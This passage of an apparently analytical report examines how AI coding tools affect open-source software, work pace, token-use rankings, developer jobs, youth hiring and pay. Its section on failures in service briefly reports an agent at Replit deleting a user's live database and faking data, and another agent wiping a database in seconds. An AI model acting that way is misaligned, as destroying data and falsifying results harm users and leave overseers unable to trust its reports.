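where σ measures how readily one program can substitute for another. Suppose agents make every program 20 percent easier to use, but lower returns halve the number of programs that people share. If average quality stays the same and σ is 2, users are 15 percent worse off. If σ is 4, they are about where they began, since they miss the lost programs less.

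If maintainers earn only from people who use their software directly, as is usual, the model predicts fewer shared programs, lower average quality and a net loss to users. The prediction reverses if only professional developers use AI and the public still uses finished software directly. Programs then become cheaper to write while maintainers keep earning from their users, so both the number and the average quality of shared programs rise.

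The best example is Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling websites. Its creator reported in early 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and its revenue by close to 80 percent, although more people were using it than ever. New questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another for help, fell even further. Malo and colleagues counted 986 in September 2026, about 99 percent below the 2022 level, though the decline had begun years before ChatGPT.

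Attention fell in these cases, but evidence that this has reduced the supply of free software is much harder to find. The number of new Python components in the PyPI library nearly doubled in the year to March 2026, which fits the model's prediction for a world in which mainly professionals use AI. It could also be too early to see a decline, because a maintainer can lose income long before abandoning a project. Companies that pay for support or employ maintainers would also soften the effect, and large companies accounted for more than two-thirds of spending on open-source services in 2022.

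### Failures in service

The public cases of serious damage mostly concern agents with access to live systems. *Vibe Coding* cites a report that Replit, a service that builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a user's live database and faked data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an anonymous forum post from May 2026 about an agent that wiped a database in nine seconds. A company can prevent such accidents by limiting what an agent is allowed to access, whatever the quality of its code. Axios also reported in May 2026 that AI coding tools had exposed sensitive corporate and personal data, which comes closer to a fault in the product itself.

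Two incidents and a news report are not enough to establish a rate. Tracing an outage to AI-written code is difficult because someone has to identify the faulty lines and then find out what wrote them. In the study of server-setup files, 72 percent of the agent pull requests the researchers identified came from agents that did not declare themselves. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had traces of coding agents by February 2026, and note that developers can switch those traces off. Agents could therefore be causing many failures or hardly any, and the public record would not show which.

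The better evidence is indirect. Google's DORA survey linked heavier AI use in 2024 with less stable releases. The company that doubled its pull requests did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, but it made more changes, so total failures still rose.

### What a lower average means

Books are a useful comparison for software because Amazon's catalogue shows both how many are published and how readers respond. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), as summarised by Imas, estimates that new e-books rose from about 100,000 a month before the surge to about 300,000 a month by late 2025, while their average quality fell.

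Readers can still gain when the average quality of new books falls, just as the number of apps that find an audience can grow while their share of all apps shrinks. In each category and month, the 100 most popular new books were no better than before, but the next thousand were better.

How much readers gain from this is less clear, and later estimates are far below the quarter to a half in the January 2026 version of the paper. In a later version, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books raised the value readers get beyond what they pay by 7 percent in 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports about 5 percent, or 10 percent if releases stayed at three times their old level. Without the increase in books, the fall in average quality would have reduced that value by 13 percent. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*,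 describes the gain as modest. Few people read most of the good titles that AI adds.

Most of the quality gap between books with and without AI-written text comes from who writes them. Newcomers wrote much of the weaker work, while authors who were already active released more books overall and kept up their output of books without AI text. This is the best support for the idea that the extra output is marginal, but it comes from publishing. The nearest equivalent in software is the growing share of new apps that hardly anyone opens.

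Part of the fall may also come from crowding, as with apps, because the book study's main measure of quality is how many people rate a book. Average star ratings fell too, which is harder to explain by crowding.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, provide evidence of crowding from 14,419 self-published novels. They compared sales up to 90 days after release for novels published in 2023 and in 2025. Revenue per novel fell in six of eight genres, and in seven among novels with no detectable AI text, so weak AI books pulling down the average cannot fully explain the decline. Authors who do not use AI can lose income even if their work is as good as before, like Cochrane's farmers who kept to the old method.

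Bad software can spread harm further than a bad book, because a faulty free component can end up inside thousands of other programs. A weak pull request also takes up a reviewer's time even if the project rejects it. Readers can ignore books that nobody recommends, but maintainers have to look at a contribution, or have an AI look at it, before they know whether it is worth having.

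## Pace of work since 2025

When a tool saves time, an employer can let staff keep the spare hours or fill them with more work. Reviewers who have twice as many changes to check are busier even if nobody planned it. It is harder to tell whether employers have also deliberately raised their demands, because company records show how much code people produced, not how hard they worked.

### Amazon's programmers

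In May 2025 the New York Times reported that some programmers at Amazon felt their jobs were starting to resemble warehouse work. Engineers told the paper that managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become stricter about deadlines. One said his team was about half its former size but still had to produce roughly as much code. Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, thought it looked like a speed-up for knowledge workers. Amazon replied that it regularly reviews its teams' staffing and may enlarge them if necessary.

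In *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark*, Landymore reported coders' complaints that AI had brought them more work and tighter deadlines instead of taking over the tedious parts of the job. According to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the company's savings from AI at the equivalent of 4,500 years of one developer's work. Managers who hear a total like that may expect similar gains from every team, including those AI helps less.

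After the team was halved, each remaining member had to produce twice as much. If AI raised their output by 26 percent, as in the company trials of Copilot, they would produce 63 percent of the old total in the same hours, and would have to work about 63 hours a week instead of 40 to produce all of it. If the tools doubled their speed, they could meet the goal in an ordinary week. The Times did not measure how much the tools raised output, and it relied on a few people at a company with tens of thousands of engineers.

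### What the task records show

Advocates of AI tools expected engineers to do less routine coding and more planning and design, while critics expected employers to ask for more code. Chen and Stratton tested both predictions using the descriptions of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. They had a language model sort a 1 percent sample into twelve kinds of work, then trained a second model on those labels to sort the rest. They counted a kind of work, such as reorganising existing code, as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. They did not count security or administration as exposed.

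Before firms adopted AI, tasks exposed to it made up 54 percent of an average worker's monthly tasks. After firms bought licences for Copilot or Cursor, the share rose by 1 percentage point. For someone who does 20 tasks a month, that is one more coding task every five months, in place of some other task.

Chen and Stratton conclude that AI tools amplify the demand for code. Engineers did not move towards planning and design, which is evidence against the optimists, but they moved so little towards coding that the study gives the critics weaker support. The share also doesn't measure the pace of work, since it would stay at 54 percent if a manager doubled everyone's workload and kept the same mix. The study covers only coding assistants, and Chen and Stratton warn that agents may have very different effects.

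A study of 718 firms that covered agents found that finished tasks rose by at most 12 percent. If many of those firms demanded a third more, their engineers did not deliver it. The engineers may still have worked harder, because reviews took longer.

Another set of records seems to show longer days. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a late-2025 report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track their engineering teams. Developers merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and made 19.6 percent more commits outside their normal hours. The company's founder, Lauren Peate, said interviews suggested that employers were expecting more, though the report could not prove that AI caused the changes.

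More evening commits don't necessarily mean more evening work. If AI lets a programmer make 20 percent more commits an hour, someone who works the same evening hours as before will record 20 percent more evening commits. Merged pull requests rose by more than that, so the figures are compatible with no extra evening work, or with much more of it if AI sped people up only a little.

### What engineers report

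*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The ninety-five people who answered both times rated how AI affected their productivity, mental effort, concentration and speed of feedback. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed readers of a newsletter about product management and careers, so its figures include designers and product managers. LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) reports a yearly survey by a publisher for engineering managers.

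| What people reported | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI improved their productivity (Vella and Blincoe) | 84% (October 2024) | 84% (April 2025) |
| AI made at least one part of their working experience worse (Vella and Blincoe) | 14% | 27% |
| Significant burnout (Segal and Rachitsky) | 45% (2025) | 56% (2026) |
| Working more hours than a year before (LeadDev) | 38% (2025) | 45% (2026) |
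| The same, most senior engineers only (LeadDev) | 28% | 53% |
| Emotionally drained at least weekly, engineers (LeadDev) | 39% | 49% |
| Emotionally drained at least weekly, chief technology officers (LeadDev) | 24% | 54% |

All three surveys suggest more strain, but none comes close to measuring a speed-up. The rise from 14 to 27 percent in Vella and Blincoe's survey represents about a dozen people, and respondents on average still rated each part of working life better than without AI. LeadDev's survey found 38 percent already working longer hours in 2025, when far fewer firms used agents, so something other than AI was probably lengthening the week as well. People who feel strongly about overwork are also more likely to fill in a survey about it.

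The Segal and Rachitsky survey has the closest thing to a direct question about speed-up. Asked what worried them about AI and their careers, 51 percent of respondents chose having to do more for the same pay, 46 percent chose an unsustainable pace, and only 22 percent chose losing their job to AI. These are fears, and the survey did not establish how many employers had raised their demands.

By April 2025, 82 percent of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said they spent less time writing code, and 69 percent felt they spent less time overall on the six standard tasks in the questionnaire. The researchers think some of the saved time went into directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it, which they call supervisory engineering work. The questionnaire had no category for this, and some engineers may not have thought of it as testing or review.

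Interviews support this. Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 software engineers, who described broken concentration, less recognition within their teams and work that meant less to them. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) concludes that engineers are becoming managers of agents, although they still design tests and algorithms themselves. More experienced engineers noticed bigger differences in their activities and in how the work felt.

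Many people like the change. In the Segal and Rachitsky survey, 82 percent said AI made them at least moderately better at their jobs, and 49 percent said it had "amplified" them as professionals. One product manager wrote that the work had "become fun again". Hoffmann's study of open-source maintainers found a shift towards coding, which MIT Sloan presents as a chance for people to do more of what they want to do.

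In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 49 percent of respondents felt amplified, 27 percent said their role had changed without becoming clearly better or worse, and 19 percent felt destabilised or diminished. They describe a workforce splitting in two, but these groups are uneven. About three-quarters of respondents chose at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI, so enthusiasm doesn't show that the pace is comfortable.

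### Counting tokens

Employers who wanted more from AI had trouble measuring what it contributed, so some measured how much people used it. They usually counted tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model reads or writes and that its maker charges for. TechSpot reported that Shopify's chief executive called AI use a "baseline expectation" and said it would count in performance reviews.

Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article about companies that rank staff by AI use, describes a table that an employee at Meta built to rank more than 85,000 colleagues by token use. The top-ranked employee used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 108,000 a second. Nobody can read at that speed, so the figure mainly reflects how many agents the person left running and how much text they processed. Amazon also had a ranking, and employees ran pointless tasks to climb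 it, which programmers call "tokenmaxxing". Ranking staff this way is a mistake because tokens are an input to their work and don't measure its output.

Both companies later retreated. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, cites reports from September 2026 that Meta had told engineers it would stop judging their impact by token counts, and had removed "usage of AI" from its review criteria. Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people on their contributions, which some employees disputed. Amazon closed its ranking and revised its guideline for software engineers in October. AI remains central under the new guideline, but usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, stresses that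 Amazon has not abandoned the metrics.

The best evidence on what such targets do comes from outside software. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many people who had never used the assistant began to, but their monthly totals bunched at 200, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company then cut the target to 100 one branch at a time, so the researchers could compare branches that had the lower target with those that did not yet have it.

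The lower target reduced queries by 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which predicts that people will spend effort on the part of the job that the company counts, and move some of it back to selling when the target falls. A usage target can therefore make people busier without making them produce more. Such targets probably do less harm to programmers, who have more use for AI than most salespeople, but nobody has run the same test on them.

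Layoffs raise the pace more directly when the goals stay the same. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, roughly a tenth of its staff. If the remaining employees had to do all the work of those who left, each would need to produce about 11 percent more. AI might well provide that gain, which is far below the doubling that the Amazon engineer described.

Meta's management made clear that it did not intend to turn time saved with AI into time off. *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee asked in July whether gains from AI could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled programme of extra holidays. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the question "very dumb" and said he hoped people would use the extra time to make more and better things for users. He later apologised for his tone.

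Rankings also matter more when people think a low score could get them laid off. Huxiu reports that 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used token counts and other records of AI activity to decide whom to lay off, and kept counting while people were on sick or maternity leave.

### Long hours and who chooses them

Some of the longest hours are at the companies that build AI. Current and former employees told the BBC of big development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that lasted for weeks and took more than 90 hours a week. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports these accounts and that of a former OpenAI employee who had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, although OpenAI had encouraged other firms to try a four-day week. At Meta, people described managers "drafting" them into AI teams, and one said that anyone who refused had to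 quit.

Fortune (2025) described start-ups on a "996" schedule, which means working 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Nearly all of the 80 people at one of them, Rilla, worked those hours. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told the team behind the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity.

Pressure to work faster can come from a manager, from competitors or from a worker's own interest, and one way to tell which is to look at what happens to someone who refuses. A person who turns down a manager's target risks a bad review or dismissal. A freelancer or start-up that doesn't match a rival's pace may lose customers, as in Cochrane's treadmill, even though nobody gave an order. Someone who stays late out of interest can go home without penalty. Employees at AI companies often cite both competition and interest. In PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks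 Become the Norm for AI Teams*, many workers said the pace had worn them down but that they kept these hours by choice. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, spoke of having good ideas in "a competition against time".

Outside those companies, some programmers give up their own time even though they have no obvious rival. One developer told LeadDev that he could keep his job within normal hours, but felt compelled to work on side projects with AI and saw his weekends "just disappear". Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger who thinks AI makes people ten times as productive, calls the effect the "AI vampire" and compares the occasional good result with a casino's random rewards. LeadDev's survey partly fits this account, because the most senior engineers and the chief technology officers, who have the most say over their own work, reported the sharpest increases in hours and exhaustion.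 Pressure from boards and investors could also explain those increases.

In Harvard Business Review in February 2026, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, described a study of voluntary extra work. Ye observed a 200-person American technology company for eight months and interviewed more than 40 people across departments. The company had not ordered anyone to use AI, but employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked more hours, "often without being asked to do so".

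Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that people had begun sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running while they did something else. They enjoyed the momentum at the time, but when they looked back over a longer period, they felt busier and less able to switch off. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, and the researchers described it as still in progress. It is useful because it suggests a sequence in which people volunteer for more work and the extra effort then becomes the standard.

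Suppose ten programmers each finish five tasks a week, and then three enthusiasts start finishing eight. The team's average rises to 5.9. A manager who plans the next quarter by that average expects 5.9 tasks a week from everyone, which puts the other seven behind. The three enthusiasts' choice has become a demand on their colleagues, though the manager meant no harm. Akron's tire builders used their quotas to prevent something similar. Programmers have no such custom, and would probably find it odd if an enthusiast slowed down for the sake of colleagues.

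### Looms, conveyors and agents

A Lowell weaver with three looms is a closer match for a programmer with several agents than anyone on Ford's line. If each agent works for T minutes before it needs an answer, and a programmer runs N of them, then on average

one agent needs attention every T / N minutes.

A programmer running four agents that each work for 20 minutes before needing help will be interrupted every five minutes on average. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, cites Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience who can run four agents on four different problems and is worn out by about eleven in the morning. Better agents work longer without help, which would mean fewer interruptions if the number of agents stayed the same. But a programmer whose agents need help half as often can also run twice as many, and would then be interrupted just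 as often.

Faster tools also remove the rest that was part of slower work. Amazon's pickers lost that rest when robots ended their walking, and one respondent to the Segal and Rachitsky survey described the same loss in office work: "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks."

Programmers differ most from assembly-line workers in who controls the pace from minute to minute. At Lordstown the line brought the next car whether or not a worker had finished. Programmers mostly have their own tasks, with deadlines days away, and can stop for ten minutes without holding up anyone else. They can also argue that a task is harder than it looks, and their manager often cannot tell whether they are right. But working on separate tasks also gives them less leverage. The General Motors workers who sat down in Flint in 1936 could bring the company to a halt by occupying a few plants, while a programmer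 who works slowly in protest mostly delays one feature.

High pay makes a faster pace easier to accept, but well-paid workers can still face a speed-up, as those who went on strike at Lordstown did. Longer hours also matter, because most programmers earn a salary. A programmer who goes from 40 to 50 hours a week on the same salary earns 20 percent less per hour, even if they chose to work the extra time.

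Programmers may also find it easier to leave, since many employers can use their skills. A firm that pushes too hard can lose the people it most wants to keep, as Ford did in 1913 before he doubled pay. That protection weakens if every employer raises its expectations at once or if layoffs make another job hard to find. It also varies widely between people. Willison chooses his own projects and hours. Srinivasa Desikan argues that accounts by people like him obscure the position of junior developers and of offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore, whose work is easiest to hand to an agent. A junior engineer in San Francisco, who described himself as "basically a proxy to Claude Code", worried that the next model might make his job unnecessary. Someone in that position will find it hard to refuse extra work.

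## Jobs and pay since 2022

A programmer can refuse extra work more easily when other employers are hiring. The United States, which has the most detailed data, has more software developers than in 2022, but companies there hire far fewer of them each year. People in their early twenties have been affected most. Pay has changed less than hiring, and there is less evidence on it.

### How many developers there are

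According to Bessen, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That is an increase of almost a fifth, or about 5.5 percent a year.

His other figures allow a check, because the number of jobs equals output divided by output per worker. Output per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year before that, and total output grew by about 9.3 percent a year. Dividing one by the other,

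1.093 / 1.06 = 1.031,

so jobs should have grown by about 3 percent a year, compared with 5 percent before 2022. Bessen gives only one growth rate for output, so this sum assumes that output grew no faster after ChatGPT than before. In that case, faster work brought no extra software and cost developers 2 points of job growth a year. The count of developers suggests a better result. For jobs to grow by 5.5 percent a year while productivity grew by 6.0, output must have grown by almost 12 percent.

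Productivity gains create jobs only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If lower prices caused all the growth in output, the elasticity was about 1.5 if output grew at 9.3 percent, and about 1.9 if it grew at 12 percent. But businesses were also rushing to build AI products, and would have paid for much of that software at the old prices. If causes other than lower prices accounted for 6 of the 9.3 percentage points, the elasticity was only about 0.55. Productivity gains would then have removed nearly 3 percent of developers' jobs each year, but the new demand would have offset that loss in the job totals.

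Official counts show slower growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives the number of developer jobs in 2025, and O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives the bureau's figure for 2024. *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, covers computer programmers, whose job is narrower and centers on coding. FRED's *Employment for Information* (2026) covers everyone who works for a software publisher.

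| Who is in the count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Bessen) | about 2.1 million (November 2022) | 2.5 million (February 2026) | +19% |
| Software developer jobs (O*NET, Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1.69 million (2024) | 1.72 million (2025) | +1.4% |
| Full-time computer programmers (FRED) | 422,000 (2022) | 352,000 (2025) | −17% |
| All staff at software publishers, 2017 = 100 (FRED) | 168.0 (2022) | 171.7 (2025) | +2% |

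Bessen's monthly figure probably comes from the government's survey of households, in which people describe their own jobs, while the official job count relies mainly on employers. The household survey interviews fairly few people in any one occupation each month, so the February record may be partly due to chance. Changes of job title explain little of the growth, because even if all 70,000 missing programmers now call themselves developers, they would make up less than a fifth of the increase. Software publishers, whose staff numbers have barely grown, employ only about 10 percent of developers.

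The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developer jobs to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 percent for all jobs. Its previous forecast for developer jobs, covering 2024 to 2034, was 16 percent.

Growth may have slowed only because the industries that employ programmers have slowed. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, tried to allow for this. They are economists at the Federal Reserve, and they studied "coders", meaning people in any job that relies heavily on programming. They worked out how fast the number of coders would have grown if coders had kept the same share of jobs within every industry:

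expected growth = the sum, over all industries, of (share of coders who work there × growth of the industry).

About 40 percent of coders work for firms that design software and computer systems for clients. If employment grew by 5 percent in that industry and 1 percent in every other, industry growth alone would be expected to raise the number of coders by 2.6 percent. If the number grew by only 1 percent, something specific to the occupation must explain the 1.6-point shortfall.

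After this adjustment, Crane and Soto found that coder employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method misses people who left to work for themselves. The estimate also starts in late 2022, when coding assistants were weak, so it includes the effects of whatever else happened to programmers at that time.

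### Openings, hires and layoffs

Job adverts for developers have partly recovered. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports data from the job site Indeed showing that American listings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Developer listings were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

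The recovery has stalled at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on more than 9,000 of them worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the year before the report in November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March. The two sources are consistent if more of the new demand comes from banks, manufacturers and other employers outside the technology industry.

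Hiring has fallen much further than openings. Rachitsky reports that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. He thinks good engineers have become harder to recruit. Companies may also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

Hiring can halve without much effect on total employment if fewer people leave. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, loses 20 in a year and hires 25, and so grows by 5. If only 8 leave the next year and the company hires 12, it still grows by 4. Its existing engineers hardly notice, but a graduate looking for a first job finds about half as many openings. CIO Dive reports that unemployment among American technology workers was 3.5 percent in April 2026, against 4.3 percent for all workers, which suggests that most people with jobs have kept them.

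Companies have blamed AI for some large layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several and found other causes. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder cited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to declare when technology causes a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 layoffs companies had reported. Companies may have reasons not to declare this.

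Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. They treat the difference as evidence that executives have fallen for a misleading story. They are probably right about the tools, but people still lost their jobs in the anticipatory cuts. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on AI adoption and job adverts found no significant effect on the labour market by March, and described the country as still at a very early stage.

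### Developers under 26

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

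Software developers are in the most exposed group. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard*, by July 2026 employment had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among those a few years older, and grown among the rest. Tech Times UK, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a fall of nearly 20 percent since 2024 for the youngest developers. That figure may come from the same payroll records as the dashboard, so it may not be independent confirmation.

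The fall came from companies hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, judging by records of how they use Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work through tasks together with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge picked up on the job, which would protect experienced staff.

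If so, companies also have a problem they can put off for years. Experienced developers were once beginners who did simple tasks while they learned. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money at once and can later hire experienced people its rivals have trained, but this fails if its rivals also stop hiring beginners.

### Is it AI?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make companies hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates, and the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. This is a weak test for software, because their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the cause, because the gap kept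 widening as rates peaked and then fell.

Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Staff at software publishers grew by almost 15 percent between 2021 and 2022, according to FRED. To see whether the later slump explains their result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed technology firms, and separately all computer occupations, and found much the same pattern. So young people in other exposed jobs, such as customer service, have suffered too. But a test that leaves out young developers cannot show how much the end of the hiring boom hurt them.

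The same goes for a change in tax law. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid them. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers made no profit, but could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025. The gap for young workers in all exposed jobs has grown since then, so the tax rule cannot be the main cause, though companies may take a while to start hiring again.

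Education is the most serious difficulty in attributing the gap to AI. Occupations that AI can help with also tend to employ college graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves, to about 9 points. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach.

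The gap is also smaller in other data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records and only 2 in a large census survey, a difference that could be chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say the disagreement is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, which makes it less of a worry for software. Danish research cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found small effects, of less than 1 percent.

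The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the fall in AI-exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier decline. This timing fits what AI tools could do in those years. AI has probably reduced hiring of young developers since 2024, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom better explain the decline in 2022 and 2023.

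### What has happened to pay

The table compares official median pay in May 2025 with 2021, the last year in the earlier table of developers' and programmers' pay. Consumer prices rose about 19 percent over that period.

| | May 2021 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $121,000 | $135,980 | +12% | −6% |
| Computer programmers | $93,000 | $100,390 | +8% | −10% |
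| All workers | $45,760 | $50,980 | +11% | −7% |

Developers' pay has fallen behind inflation since 2022 by about as much as the typical worker's, and a developer still earns 2.7 times the median. On Bessen's figures, output per developer rose by about 19 percent between 2022 and 2025, but the typical developer's real salary did not rise. The model in the opening section would have predicted only a small increase. With ordinary values for the elasticity of demand (1.5) and the supply of labour, a 19 percent gain in productivity raises pay by less than 4 percent.

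The median can also hide a fall in pay for the same job. Suppose a team has six senior developers on $150,000 and four juniors on $90,000, an average of $126,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $135,000 without anyone getting a raise. Employers have been hiring fewer juniors, so pay for the same job may have done worse than the table suggests. The official survey also pools three years of answers, so changes show up in it slowly.

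Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check for this effect because they can track the same people from month to month. Among workers who stayed with one employer, real base pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but the differences were small. Starting pay had no clear relation to exposure for young new hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. Software developers aged 22 to 25 were an exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT, possibly because companies first stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, though the gap has since narrowed.

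Base pay and the official figures both exclude bonuses and shares, and the official survey also does not record experience. Neither source can therefore show whether senior developers' total pay, the figure optimists and pessimists most need, has risen or fallen.

### Freelancers

Freelancers agree a new price for every job, so cheaper code should affect their pay before it affects salaries. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses spending records from the business customers of Ramp, an expense management company that employs Stevens. The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in spring 2022 bought none three years later.

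Stevens estimates that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelance marketplaces. A middle group spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the time of the employee who now does the job with AI, so the saving is smaller than it looks. The sample also exaggerates the decline in freelance spending because it includes only firms that were already buying freelance work in early 2022. It counts the lost spending of firms that finished a project and left, but omits firms that started buying later.

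These figures cover all freelance work, including design and marketing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that studies separating kinds of work find that demand for freelance writing and translation has fallen by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI skills has grown. Even where AI helps freelancers, clients want fewer beginners. Stevens cites research that found large falls in adverts for freelance coding, and other research in which ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming from other fields. Fewer jobs and more people able to do them should push prices down, but none of these results includes freelance programmers' hourly rates, which would be the most direct test.

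### Four arguments about who gains

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for engineers will hold up or grow, because people must still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026), Stephan Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, expects more software and fewer developers. LSRX's blog essay *The Uberization of Software* (2026) compares programmers with taxi drivers after Uber arrived. The economists Autor and Thompson, whose theory Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise, argue that pay depends on which of a job's tasks the machine takes over.

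| Argument | Jobs | Pay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Steady or rising | Less for pure coding skill | Software output grows for years while the number of engineers falls |
| Schmidt | Falling | More for people who know what to build | Developer jobs keep growing as agents spread |
| LSRX | More people doing the work | Falling | Newcomers pour in and pay still keeps up with that of other workers |
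| Autor and Thompson | Fewer if the machine takes the easy tasks, more if it takes the expert ones | Higher if it takes the easy tasks, lower if it takes the expert ones | Jobs and pay move together when demand has not changed |

Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on how little of a developer's job is coding. They cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. By Brooks's formula, a tool that removed coding altogether would make a developer between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. Evidence from an earlier generation of AI also supports them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI. Occupations shrank relative to others in the same firm when AI could do more of their tasks on average. But they grew when AI could do some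 of their tasks well and others hardly at all, because people moved their effort to the remaining tasks. A developer's job looks like the second kind.

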